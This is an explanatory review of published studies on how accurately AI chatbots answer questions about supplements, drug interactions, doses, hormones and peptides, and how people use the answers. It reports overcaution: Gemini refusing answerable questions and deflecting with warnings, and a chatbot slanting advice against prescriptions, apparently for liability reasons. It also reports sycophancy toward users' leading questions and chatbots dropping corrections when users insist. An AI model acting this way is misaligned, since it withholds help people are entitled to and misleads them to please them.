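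Several of the difficult questions were about how to get a particular nutrient. Seaweed, for example, contains iodine, but the amount varies widely, and both too little and too much can disturb the thyroid. Brazil nuts raise the same problem with selenium. Some answers were unclear about which sources of B12 are reliable. Other difficult questions concerned pregnancy, infant feeding, kidney disease, and nerve symptoms after a switch to a vegan diet. Numbness or tingling can be a sign of B12 deficiency, which can cause lasting nerve damage, so these symptoms call for a prompt medical appointment as well as a supplement.

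Zhou and colleagues note that many of the flagged answers were partly right, and readers could not have identified the problem from the accuracy ratings. ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek each had a median accuracy of 4 out of 5. Readability did not indicate safety either, as Gemini's answers were the easiest to read but it had the second-highest number of flagged answers.

The raters defined potential harm broadly, including missing warnings and too much reassurance, and the study didn't measure what happened when people followed the advice. The team asked each question only once and allowed no follow-up. On the other hand, all five chatbots ran in modes that reason for longer before answering. Most people use ChatGPT at lower settings, so everyday answers could be worse.

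### Whether the answers have improved

There is little direct evidence that chatbots' answers have improved, because these researchers asked different questions and graded the answers in different ways. The one repeated test compared GPT-4 in 2023 with GPT-4o in 2024, and the gain of about three percentage points was too small to distinguish from chance.

The 2026 results look better than the older ones. A chatbot guessing at random about supplements would be very unlikely to answer the marathon questions without a clear error. But advice for healthy runners is well established, whereas Copilot was asked whether royal jelly treats diabetes. None of the seven studies asked a 2026 model questions of that kind. The test of 180 Japanese questions would be easy to repeat, and current models would probably do better on it, given how much scores on general medical tests have risen.

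A better model might not fix Copilot's problems, however. If poor web pages made GPT-4's answers worse, they could do the same to the answers of a newer model that searches the web, unless it is also better at selecting and evaluating sources. Researchers could test this by repeating the study and asking every question twice, once with search and once without.

### Interactions and the contents of the bottle

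Only one of the seven studies, from Memorial Sloan Kettering, set out to cover interactions. In *Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation–Based Large Language Model*, Hou, Gubili and colleagues (2026) asked nine general models five questions about each of 26 herbs and supplements, including turmeric, melatonin and green tea. The questions covered safety, symptoms, benefits during cancer treatment, expected effects, and interactions with drugs. The models were from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and were available in April 2025. Three reviewers, who didn't know which model had written an answer, divided the substances among themselves and judged whether the answers were correct.

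The best general models were correct about 16 of the 26 substances (61.5%) and the worst about 7 (26.9%), while a chatbot that answers from the hospital's About Herbs database was correct about 24. The hospital's researchers built that chatbot, so they had a stake in the result. The models answered five questions about each substance but received one score for it, so a single false statement may have been enough to fail a substance. Surprisingly, GPT-3.5, the oldest of OpenAI's models in the test, tied for first among the general models and beat GPT-4o. With only 26 substances, scoring a few of them differently could reverse the order.

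Hou and colleagues don't report how the models did on interactions alone. A model that explained turmeric's effects well but missed its interactions could get the same total as one that did the reverse. St. John's wort was not among the 26, nor among the 30 best-sellers in the Japanese tests. These results therefore don't directly measure how often a chatbot would warn the woman on the contraceptive pill.

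A chatbot usually can't determine what a particular bottle contains, and a good reply would include that warning. It might also suggest a brand with a seal from an independent laboratory such as USP or NSF. A chatbot with web search could look for recalls. Researchers could easily test all of this. For example, they could ask about the memory supplement that a distributor recalled in January 2024 and count how many chatbots find the recall before recommending a dose.

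## Answers about medicines and hormones

In tests published in 2025 and 2026, chatbots mostly got general facts about medicines right and did worse when the answer depended on the details of a case. Researchers have tested little beyond general questions about hormones, although hormone treatment depends heavily on a person's blood test results.

Graders have a firmer standard for medicines than for supplements, because they can check an answer against the official label. Chatbots have difficulty applying the label to a particular person, who may take six other drugs or have poor kidney function.

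### Checking an interaction

To check for interactions, a chatbot needs a full list of what the person takes, including herbs and over-the-counter medicines. It also needs the doses and how each product is taken, since a skin cream may matter much less than a tablet. The person's age and kidney function should be included too, because they can make a tolerable combination dangerous.

The most demanding recent test used real patients. Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, collected the medication lists of 101 people in intensive care at a Turkish hospital on one day in September 2025. They gave each list to GPT-5 and told it to report only interactions that were major or that ruled out the combination. The standard for comparison was the interaction checker in UpToDate, a subscription reference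 for clinicians. GPT-5 raised 726 alerts, about seven per patient, and UpToDate rated the same combinations much less severely:

| UpToDate's rating | GPT-5's alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No known interaction | 349 | 48% |
| No action needed | 35 | 5% |
| Monitor the patient | 262 | 36% |
| Consider changing treatment | 59 | 8% |
| Avoid the combination | 21 | 3% |

Only the last two groups count as serious, so 89% of the alerts were false alarms or exaggerated by this standard. The typical patient took eight drugs, which make 28 possible pairs, and GPT-5 rated roughly a quarter of all pairs serious. It still missed 25, or about three in ten, of the interactions for which UpToDate advises considering a change of treatment.

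The study's headline figures are less useful than these counts. Its "sensitivity" of 69.8% measures how well the two systems agreed on which of two serious grades a patient belonged in, not the share of serious interactions that GPT-5 found. The paper also reports that the median patient had no interaction on UpToDate and that 84 of the 101 patients had a serious one. These can't both be right. Ceylan and colleagues add that UpToDate isn't a perfect standard, so some of the extra alerts may have been reasonable.

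The errors in Google's AI Overviews, by contrast, were mostly omissions. This may be because GPT-5 was told to look for interactions in a list of drugs, while the people asking Google had often asked about something else. If the woman on the contraceptive pill asks whether St. John's wort is safe with it, she will probably get a warning. Someone who pastes in eight medicines may get seven warnings, most of them needless, and then stop a medicine they need or overlook a warning that matters.

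*Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* (Sametinger, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports a June 2024 test of Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4, and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The researchers asked each chatbot four questions about each of 20 cancer drugs, including whether the drug interacts with other drugs or with food. A medical student graded the answers against a German hospital's fact sheets, and a pharmacist and a physician reviewed the grading. Copilot's answers averaged 93% for accuracy and Gemini's 98%, but they contained only 60% and 69% of the relevant points in the fact sheets. Gemini was least accurate on interactions. It also refused to answer nine times, sometimes after answering the identical question.

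Gemini's double-check feature highlighted in orange any passage in an answer that might conflict with other web pages or had no match on them. Sametinger and colleagues could grade 185 of the orange passages, and all of those were true.

The test closest to the woman's situation is *The Role of Large Language Models in Hormonal Contraception Consultation* (Psilopatis, Emons and Zwimpfer, 2026). Two gynecologists judged how ChatGPT, Gemini and OpenEvidence replied to ten invented contraception cases, which covered topics including drug interactions and contraindications. Ten cases can reveal what kinds of mistake a chatbot makes, but they are too few to measure how often it makes a rare one. A chatbot that handled all ten correctly could still be wrong in as many as a quarter of similar cases.

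### Working out a dose or a missed dose

The right dose depends on what the drug is for and on the exact product, because two tablets of the same drug may release it at different speeds. Children's doses usually depend on weight, and an adult with poor kidney function may need less of a drug that leaves the body in urine.

Most of the evidence on doses comes from tests of old models. *Artificial Intelligence for Medicines Information*, a 2026 review, describes a comparison in which GPT-4 scored 84% on dose recommendations, ahead of GPT-3.5 and Google Bard. About one in six of GPT-4's recommendations was wrong, and accuracy varied with the disease and the organ involved. In another study in the review, GPT-4 agreed with Micromedex, a drug database, on 81% of judgments about drug safety in kidney disease, compared with 65% for GPT-3.5. Current models may be more accurate than GPT-4, but that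 would need to be tested.

Chatbots seem to do poorly on questions about children's medicines. *Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot*, published in December 2025, tested the three chatbots on drug questions from Thailand. ChatGPT was fully correct on side effects and general product information, but all three did poorly on children's medicines, herbal supplements and identifying a drug. Each category had only four questions, so one wrong answer changes a score by 25 points. The result for children is still plausible. The right amount of a liquid medicine depends on the child's weight, the dose per kilogram and the strength of the liquid, and a mistake in any of them makes the answer wrong.

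Advice about a missed contraceptive pill depends on the type of pill, how late the woman is, how many others she has missed, where she is in the pack and whether she has had sex in the past few days. Some progestin-only pills count as missed when they are three hours late, while a combined pill counts as missed when it is about a day late.

There is little evidence on chatbot answers about missed doses. A 2024 pilot, *Use of Generative AI for Improving Health Literacy in Reproductive Health*, asked ChatGPT 11 questions about a missed pill from four accounts whose holders had different backgrounds, to reveal any bias. The first question asked what to do after missing a day and did not mention the type of pill. The researchers also compared ChatGPT with Google, but they entered only the first question into Google, so the comparison was uneven.

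### Deciding whether to start or stop

Whether someone should start a medicine depends on their diagnosis, the other treatments they have tried, their medical history and whether they could be pregnant. Whether they should stop depends on why a doctor prescribed it and how long they have taken it. Someone who suddenly stops taking an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots, may have a stroke. Someone who suddenly stops prednisone after taking it for months can become seriously ill, because their adrenal glands have cut back on making cortisol and need time to recover.

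Alzahrani and colleagues cite an earlier Saudi survey in which nearly a third of participants said they had changed a decision about medication on ChatGPT's advice. But accuracy tests rarely isolate advice on such decisions. In *Evaluation of large language model responses to patient questions* (2026), for example, Khan, Chaudhary and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4.5, Gemini Pro 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 on 11 frequently asked questions about five anticoagulants. General questions don't require a model to weigh a patient's risk of stroke against their risk of bleeding.

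*Evaluation of the Accuracy and Reliability of Responses Generated by Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2025, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Gemini Advanced 2.0 on patient cases from medical journals, including whether the patients' drug treatment was correct. Gemini was less accurate than the others. Its replies were long and imprecise, and it often avoided a specific answer by citing the danger of following treatment without a doctor. All four models had scored between 83% and 86% on 240 exam questions in hospital pharmacy, so Gemini's weakness on the cases was not visible in its exam score.

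The patient may also leave out the fact that decides the answer. *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt* (Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn, 2026) uses the case of a 23-year-old woman who asks GPT-4o and OpenBioLLM whether retinoids are safe for her acne. Retinoids taken by mouth can cause severe birth defects, so a safe answer depends on whether she could become pregnant. The paper also shows how a model could help her rewrite the question to include the facts that matter. That would be more useful than a general instruction to see a doctor, because she would know what to bring up.

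Chatbots have improved since an early comparison at Hannover Medical School in Germany, where a drug information center answers doctors' questions. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) put 70 real queries from 2023, nearly all about particular patients, to GPT-3.5. Three evaluators found factual errors in 33% to 56% of its answers, depending on the evaluator, and in 6% to 17% of those by the center's physicians. GPT-3.5 described Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller. The physicians' worst errors were omissions, such as not mentioning that taking aspirin with another blood thinner raises the risk of bleeding.

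The evaluators could almost always tell which answers came from ChatGPT, and this may have biased them. GPT-3.5 also received the queries in German, with the doctors' abbreviations unexplained. Its error rate no longer applies to current models, and a 2026 model would probably not mistake insulin for a painkiller.

### Why hormone regimens are harder

Many medicines have a standard dose that suits most adults, but with thyroid hormone or testosterone, a clinician chooses a starting dose and adjusts it after a blood test some weeks later. A person who asks a chatbot whether to change the dose is therefore asking it to interpret a test result, which means little unless the chatbot knows when and how the laboratory obtained it.

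Testosterone is naturally highest in the early morning, particularly in younger men, so an afternoon sample can make a healthy man look deficient. After a testosterone injection, the level rises and then falls until the next one, so the same regimen can look excessive a few days after an injection and inadequate just before the next. TSH, the pituitary hormone that clinicians use to judge a thyroid medication dose, takes around six weeks to settle after a change, and someone who tests after two weeks may adjust a dose that was already right.

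The risk of blood clots from estrogen depends on how it is taken. Estrogen from tablets passes through the liver before reaching the rest of the body, and it makes the liver produce more clotting proteins. Patches and gels largely avoid this, so a woman who has had a blood clot may be able to use a patch when a tablet would be too dangerous. A woman who still has her uterus normally needs a second hormone alongside estrogen, because estrogen alone raises her risk of cancer in the lining of the uterus. Testosterone treatment suppresses sperm production, but a man who asks about feeling tired may not think to mention that he wants children.

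### The same number in two units

Suppose someone tells a chatbot, "My testosterone came back at 10." American laboratories usually report testosterone in nanograms per deciliter (ng/dL), while British and many other laboratories use nanomoles per liter (nmol/L). One nmol/L is about 28.8 ng/dL, so:

10 nmol/L × 28.8 ≈ 290 ng/dL

That is close to the lower limit of the usual male range, which many clinicians put at about 300 ng/dL. A result of 10 ng/dL is about a thirtieth of that limit. What the number means also depends on who is asking:

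| Person asking | If the result is 10 nmol/L | If the result is 10 ng/dL |
|---|---|---|
| Man on testosterone replacement | Borderline, and the time of the sample may explain it | Extremely low, so either the treatment is failing or something went wrong with the test |
| Transgender woman lowering her testosterone | Treatment has not lowered it enough | Testosterone is fully suppressed |

A chatbot that assumes the wrong unit could encourage a man with a borderline result to raise his dose sharply, or tell a transgender woman that a treatment is working when it isn't. This example is hypothetical, and a careful chatbot would ask for the unit or for the normal range that laboratories print beside the result. Connected medical records should reduce the risk, because they normally store the unit with the number.

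Unit errors may be more dangerous for estradiol, the main form of estrogen, than for testosterone. Estradiol's two common units differ by a factor of only about 3.7, so a result in the wrong unit can still look plausible. A testosterone result that is off by a factor of 29 is more likely to make someone check.

### Tests on prescribed hormones

The published tests described here used general questions and mostly models that are now old. None included an individual's blood result and a question about what to do with the dose.

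The main study of chatbot answers about testosterone replacement measured the quality of the writing more than its accuracy. *Responses of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots to Testosterone Replacement Therapy* (2025) put 11 common patient questions to ChatGPT 3.5, Google Bard, Bing Chat and Perplexity no later than September 2024. Two urology specialists and two medical students scored the replies with DISCERN, which rates health information on features such as whether it names its sources and describes risks and alternatives. Bard scored highest, with 56.5 out of 75, and Bing Chat lowest, with 40. A reply can score well on DISCERN and still contain a dangerous mistake. The researchers write that most replies were accurate and some were medically incorrect, but they give no count.

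In *Evaluation of the accuracy and readability of large language model responses* (2025), four experts judged chatbot answers to 20 patient questions about menopausal hormone therapy, without knowing which model had written each one. They rated 70% of ChatGPT 3.5's answers accurate, 60% of GPT-4's and 30% of Gemini's. The gap between ChatGPT 3.5 and GPT-4 is only two questions, too small to show that the older model was better. On 15 questions for clinicians, the four systems tested scored between 47% and 67%. OpenEvidence scored 60%, the same as ChatGPT 3.5.

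Those scores may depend a good deal on the questions. *Performance of large language models as an information resource*, published in June 2026, tested the same four systems with questions about a condition in which periods stop, often because of stress, heavy exercise or too little food. Gemini accurately answered 8 of 11 patient questions, and OpenEvidence accurately answered all 15 clinician questions. Advice on menopausal hormones has changed over the years, and models may have been trained on both old and new guidance, which could explain their lower scores on that topic.

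Chatbots' best results on hormones are for thyroid treatment. In *Evaluation of accuracy, quality, and readability of information on hypothyroidism*, Ruan, Shao and colleagues (2025) put 27 questions based on a 2017 clinical guideline to ChatGPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5. Eighteen were about treatment, including how to set the first dose and what to monitor. Two reviewers scored accuracy from 1 to 6, and the models averaged between 5.3 and 5.6, with no answer in the low range. On the DISCERN quality scale, Gemini averaged 51 for its answers about treatment and 61 for those about diagnosis.

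A published guideline contained the answers to the thyroid questions, which made them easier. The researchers also told each chatbot to act as an experienced thyroid surgeon and to point out gaps in the evidence, instructions that few patients would give. A harder test would be to give a chatbot a patient's age, heart history and last two TSH results and ask whether to change the dose.

No published study appears to have tested chatbot answers about doses or blood tests for transgender hormone therapy, although people who take hormones without a doctor need this information. Two studies cover questions that a patient might take to a doctor. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Uncover Stroke and Seizure Risk*, Williamson, Hirani and Etienne asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini and Meta AI how the treatment affects the risk of stroke and seizures. They compared the replies with international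 guidelines or, where those didn't cover the question, with journal papers. Most replies reflected the real uncertainty in the field, and all four chatbots recommended consulting a health care provider, but none cited academic sources consistently. The study, presented as a conference abstract, didn't score accuracy. In *Evaluation of Information About Cardiovascular Implications of Gender-Affirming Care*, Deb, Fradley and colleagues (2025) examined chatbot answers about heart risks with tools meant for rating patient leaflets.

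### Anabolic steroids and peptides

Anabolic steroids are testosterone and its synthetic relatives, which some people take without a prescription to build muscle. No published test appears to have examined chatbots' answers about steroid regimens. The February 2025 test of five chatbots covered athletic performance but gave no separate score for drugs.

Such a test would be hard to grade. No regulator has approved a dose for bodybuilding, so graders would have no label to check against. The contents of the vial are also uncertain, so a chatbot could do every calculation correctly and still be wrong about what the person is injecting. *Anabolic-androgenic steroid testing as a tool for consumer engagement and harm reduction* cites earlier work reporting that more than 66% of products contain undeclared, misidentified or contaminated substances.

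Piatkowski, Nagata and Nielsen (2026) argue in *What anabolic–androgenic steroids reveal about the limits of current harm reduction models* that services designed around overdoses and infections fit steroid users poorly, because steroids often damage organs and the damage builds up over years. A user's report of feeling well after three months is therefore little evidence that a regimen is safe. Online forums are full of such reports, and chatbots may repeat them because, according to BMJ Group, chatbots' data include question-and-answer forums and social media.

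Peptides are short chains of amino acids. Some are approved medicines, including semaglutide, which people take for diabetes and weight loss. Others, such as BPC-157, are experimental drugs that people buy on a gray market and inject. Little clinical evidence supports the claimed benefits of the gray-market products, according to *The US is hooked on unregulated peptides* (Brookshire, 2026). *People Say These Peptides Hurt Them* (Maxmen, 2026) reports that some users complain of migraines, eye pain and fatigue, but that it is hard to establish whether the peptides caused these symptoms.

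Accuracy tests exist for approved peptides. *Accuracy of Large Language Model Responses Versus Internet Searches* (Tan, Sng and Lee, 2025) compared GPT-4o with Google on 17 questions about semaglutide and similar drugs. A good score on those questions wouldn't show that a chatbot is accurate about BPC-157, because semaglutide has large trials and an official label for a model to learn from. Tests on unapproved peptides are hard to find, and there may be none. Researchers could still create one by asking chatbots for the right dose of BPC-157, then counting how often they correctly answer that nobody has established a safe dose and how often they give a number.

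### Community guides compared with chatbots

Many people who take hormones without a prescription still learn from each other. Researchers at Griffith University in Australia studied more than 5,000 forum posts about stopping steroids, according to The Medical Republic's *Aussies looking online to quit steroids*. They found that users relied on their peers for advice on post-cycle therapy (taking other drugs to restart the body's own testosterone production).

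When a community guide cites its sources, a reader can check whether a recommended blood level comes from a clinical guideline or from one member's experience. Even if the author uses a pseudonym, a reader can look through years of their posts, see whether earlier advice proved correct and perhaps discover that they sell the product. A chatbot's answer may have no links, or links that don't support it, and it can combine a guideline with an anonymous post in one confidently worded sentence.

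Other users can also correct a forum post. If a member proposes a dangerous dose, a more experienced member may object, and later readers can see the objection. A chatbot conversation is private, so any correction has to come from the chatbot's replies, and chatbots sometimes drop a correction when the user insists.

But public correction works only if a knowledgeable person reads the post. The same Griffith research found misinformation and inconsistent advice on the forums, Refractor reports. People who became ill may have stopped posting, which would make the regimens of those who still post look safer than they are. In a community where high doses are common, a moderately high dose can seem cautious. Volunteers who lose interest in a guide may also leave it online for years after it is out of date.

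Careful use of these resources doesn't guarantee safety either. *Harm reduction techniques among cisgender gay, bisexual, and queer men* reports on interviews with 12 steroid users between November 2021 and May 2023. The men described planning and researching their use and monitoring themselves for harm, and all 12 had experienced complications. The study was small and wasn't designed to measure risk, so it can't show whether the research and monitoring helped. The men also felt that doctors who simply told them to stop were moralizing and gave them no useful advice.

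A chatbot has some advantages over a community guide. It can ask about a past blood clot or explain an unfamiliar line on a lab report. A forum member giving personal advice may know less about someone's history than a chatbot with access to their records. A chatbot that searches the web can also cite a community guide, but readers will see other users' corrections only if they open the page.

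## What people ask, leave out and do with the answer

Most accuracy tests give a chatbot a complete question and grade its reply. Outside a test, a person has to decide which facts to mention, find the important part of the reply and then act on it. A mistake at any of these points can lead to a poor decision, even when the model would answer a complete question correctly.

### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports a University of Oxford study that measured how much these steps matter. The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Between August and October 2024, each participant read one or two of ten scenarios and played the patient. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the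 cinema. Participants chose one of five actions, from care at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the best action for each, and four other doctors had supplied the relevant conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the web before answering) or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models.

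| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one afterwards | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right action | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

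The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, about 60 percentage points more than the people who used them. Roughly 26 of those points were lost because no relevant condition came up in the conversation, and the other 34 or so because one came up but the participant didn't list it. Part of this may be because participants listed fewer conditions on average (1.33) than the models suggested per conversation (2.21), and a longer list is more likely to include a relevant one.

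The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of listing a relevant condition and was also better at identifying the more serious conditions.

The chatbots made no measurable difference to what people decided to do. Overall, participants chose the right action 43% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and they tended to choose actions that were not urgent enough. The models alone chose the right action only 56.3% of the time, so even participants who described everything perfectly and followed the model's advice exactly would have improved by only about 13 percentage points.

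None of the participants had the symptoms they read about. Someone with a frightening headache might describe it either more or less carefully than a paid volunteer.

### What people leave out

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. One participant seems to have held back facts on purpose, to test whether the model's suggestions fitted those facts.

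These people had just read a description of the case. A patient at home has to notice the symptoms first and then guess which ones matter. A question about one herb and one pill involves fewer facts than a diagnosis, but the woman considering St. John's wort still has to mention her contraceptive. Feeling low would not remind her to do so.

Real health questions are often very short. In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) picked out about 11,000 English health conversations from two large public collections of chatbot logs. The average message was 24 tokens (words or pieces of words), probably fewer than 20 words. The HealthBench questions that researchers sent to Google in September 2026 averaged more than 40 words, giving the system about twice as much text. In 55% of the logged conversations, the person sent only one message, so if the chatbot asked for more information,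 it got none.

Paruchuri and colleagues don't report how often people left out something important, which would be hard to count because unmentioned facts don't appear in the log. They could see only the omissions that users later corrected. For example, one person asked how to lower a lab value and only afterwards mentioned that a clinician had called it genetic and said nothing could be done about it.

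Some users ask leading questions, in which the user proposes a treatment and asks the chatbot to confirm it, such as "Will St. John's wort help my low mood?" rather than "What would help my low mood?" Leading questions made up about 23% of messages asking for a treatment recommendation and appeared in about a third of the conversations with such messages. An AI model did the labeling, and a person who checked 100 of its labels agreed with 88.

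Many leading questions are harmless because the proposed treatment is sensible. Two clinicians each reviewed the same 75 leading questions. One judged the proposed treatment inappropriate in 26 of them and the other in 28, but both objected to only 18. People who already have an unsuitable treatment in mind are the most exposed to sycophancy, and they probably made 5% to 10% of all requests for a treatment recommendation. The lower figure counts treatments that both clinicians judged inappropriate, and the higher figure counts those that at least one did.

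In some of the inappropriate questions, users asked what dose of an herb or supplement to take for a condition it isn't an accepted treatment for. A chatbot can accurately give the usual dose and still leave the user worse off, because it hasn't addressed whether to take the product at all. In another case, a parent wanted to carry out a procedure on a child at home. The model correctly replied that only professionals should do it, but then explained how to do it.

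The logs are an imperfect sample of patients. Some conversations are years old, and some questions may have come from students or researchers. People may also have been more guarded if they knew their messages would enter a public collection.

Researchers often have a second AI model play the patient instead of recruiting people. Bean and colleagues tried this with their own scenarios, and the simulated patients did much better than the human ones, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and choosing the right action in 57.3%. The simulated patients also varied far less. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one. Their scores on a scenario were only weakly related to people's scores for choosing an action, and unrelated to people's scores for naming conditions. Tests of sycophancy that rely on simulated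 patients may therefore poorly predict how conversations with real people turn out.

### Whether the chatbot asks for more

Doctors ask questions because they expect patients to leave things out, but chatbots have often answered without asking. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Google researchers Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash with a version they had trained to ask questions. The standard version's first reply contained no question in 90% of conversations and a specific clarifying question in 8%. The retrained version asked a clarifying question in 88% of its first replies.

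Chatbots may have started to ask more questions since then. In the triage retest, the newer models asked questions in over a third of their prose replies. But those replies were to patients describing symptoms, while many of the questions in the Google study were about other topics, such as diet or a vaccine.

People seem to like it when a chatbot asks them questions before answering. In an early round of interviews, eight of ten participants preferred a chatbot that asked questions for four turns before answering over one that answered immediately. In the main comparison, 130 American adults tried the retrained and standard versions on a health question of their own, without knowing which was which. They rated the retrained version more helpful and better tailored to their situation. Conversations about the cause of a symptom lasted an average of five turns with the retrained version and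 3.3 with the standard one.

However, participants showed no clear preference when researchers asked which version they would want next time. The retrained version also displayed its answer in a separate column beside the questions, so the layout may have contributed to its better ratings.

People can easily miss a chatbot's question, so its placement matters. In another round of interviews, a version of the chatbot placed its questions inside or at the end of long answers, and only one of ten participants answered them directly. One participant took them for "rhetorical questions to consider". If a chatbot asked the woman whether she takes any other medicines at the end of six paragraphs about St. John's wort, she might never answer.

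Sayres and colleagues measured satisfaction, not accuracy, and told participants not to act on the answers. In principle, chatbots should do better if they ask more questions, since missing facts caused many of the failures in the Oxford study. But Sayres and colleagues cite earlier work in which models performed worse when instructed to ask clarifying questions. A bad question can frustrate the user or send the conversation in the wrong direction. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* (2026), a commentary from the American Academy of Family Physicians, argues that chatbots need to get much better at asking the right questions, because patients may not know which facts are relevant.

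### How people read the answer

Only 34% of the conditions that the models suggested to the Oxford participants were correct, compared with 38.7% of the conditions that participants went on to list. Someone picking from the suggestions at random would have been right 34% of the time, so the participants' own judgment added very little.

The replies gave participants little help in choosing. Two people described severe headaches and other signs of a subarachnoid hemorrhage (a bleed around the brain) in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Each saw only one reply, so neither had reason to suspect that the advice depended on a few words. In two other conversations, the model started with a correct suggestion but added wrong ones after the participant gave more detail. One reply recommended part of a US phone number and the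 Australian emergency line to a participant in a British study.

That last mistake is easy to spot, and some participants did notice errors and steer the conversation back. Others relied on tone, including one who said "the AI seemed pretty confident". That is a poor reason to believe a chatbot, because chatbots have reported high confidence even when they underestimated an emergency.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) suggests that laypeople may be able to judge little more than a reply's tone and clarity. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated replies from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions written as a patient might ask them. The physicians saw clear differences and rated ChatGPT the most accurate and complete and the least likely to cause harm. The laypeople rated all three favorably and hardly distinguished between them. They tended to find ChatGPT's replies harder to understand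 when physicians rated them more accurate and complete, but they put more trust in the Gemini replies that physicians rated more accurate. With so few raters, most of them young and well educated, the study can't establish how the public judges such answers. But its findings are consistent with the Oxford result, in which people were shown correct suggestions and didn't pick them out.

### Trials with newer models

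The models in the Oxford trial are out of date, as heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* pointed out when it reported the results. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but are unsure whether their users would do any better. The models in the trial sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about conditions for which the participants using them scored below 20%, which suggests that improving a model's medical knowledge may not help its users much.

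But people who use newer models probably have more to gain from following their advice on what action to take. The six models in the triage retest picked the right urgency for about 80% of the vignettes, while the Oxford models, working alone, chose the right action 56.3% of the time. The two studies used different cases, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

A large Chinese trial used somewhat newer models. It ran from April to July 2025 with a target of 6,360 adults, according to Syfrah (2025), a website that republishes trial registrations. Each person read one of 48 short cases and guessed the diagnosis and the urgency, then looked the case up with either DeepSeek (V3 or R1) or a search engine and answered again. Because everyone answered twice, the researchers can measure how much each tool improved a person's first guess, which the Oxford team couldn't do.

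The registration contains no results, and one of its rules could favor DeepSeek. The researchers planned to exclude people who finished in under six minutes in the DeepSeek group, but under three minutes in the search group. Someone who rushed through in four minutes would therefore be counted only if they were in the search group.

The strongest evidence on real patients comes from a trial that Chen, Li and colleagues ran at a public hospital in Sichuan, China, in June and early July 2025 (*Directional AI Advice*, 2026). Patients who booked online with certain doctors had a 50% chance of receiving a link to a chatbot they could use before the visit. A health care startup had built the chatbot on a general-purpose language model. The researchers compared what the doctors did across 11,666 visits.

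Offering the chatbot lowered the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from 23%. Only 17.1% of the patients who got the link used it. If the link made no difference to the rest, the whole effect came from those users:

4.6 ÷ 0.171 ≈ 27 percentage points fewer prescriptions

By the same calculation, testing was 16 points higher. These effects are very large for such brief conversations. The 956 visits with usable logs had 1,192 exchanges in total, so most patients sent one message and read one reply.

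The change went in the direction the chatbot advised. The chatbot attached a caution to 91% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine and 88% of its mentions of antibiotics, but recommended tests without reservation in 94.5% of its mentions of them. It usually raised these subjects itself, bringing up medicines in 59% of its replies although patients mentioned them in only 11% of their messages. Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to liability, because a developer could get into legal trouble for recommending a drug that harms someone but bears none of the cost of an unnecessary test.

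It is unclear whether the patients were better off. Doctors in China are known to overprescribe, so some of the missing prescriptions were probably unnecessary, but others may have been for treatment the patient needed. Patients offered the chatbot were slightly less likely to come back within two weeks, but the difference could be due to chance. Doctors found patients who had used AI easier to talk to and clearer about their symptoms.

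Chen and colleagues also cite a 2026 trial by Tao and colleagues in which a chatbot shortened consultations and improved coordination by taking patients' histories, suggesting preliminary diagnoses and ordering tests. Those patients then saw a specialist, whereas a person using ChatGPT at home has to interpret the answer alone, as the Oxford participants did.

### Following and checking the advice

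The most specific figures on what people do with a chatbot's advice come from Yun and Bickmore (2025), a survey of 297 people on Prolific, 63 of whom had used a chatbot for health information. Of those, 48.4% had followed the advice and 19.4% had cross-checked it. These percentages correspond to 30 and 12 people out of 62, so one person probably didn't answer. Because the group is so small, the true share who follow the advice could easily be anywhere from 36% to 61%, even if this were a random sample of chatbot users, which it wasn't.

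At least 18 of the 30 people who followed the advice did not check it, since only 12 people checked.

Both rates were lower for chatbots than for search engines, health websites, forums and social media. People may check chatbot advice less because they have less reason to check advice they don't intend to follow. A chatbot also gives one answer, while someone using a search engine often sees several sources and may compare them with little effort. When people did check something they had read online, they most often asked a health professional.

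Chen and colleagues cite a higher rate from a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues, in which a large majority of users followed personal advice from chatbots even when the stakes were high. Following advice can mean anything from drinking more water to stopping a prescription, so a single rate for all health advice may not be very useful. In the earlier Saudi survey, nearly a third of participants had changed a decision about medication, which is closer to the riskier end of that range.

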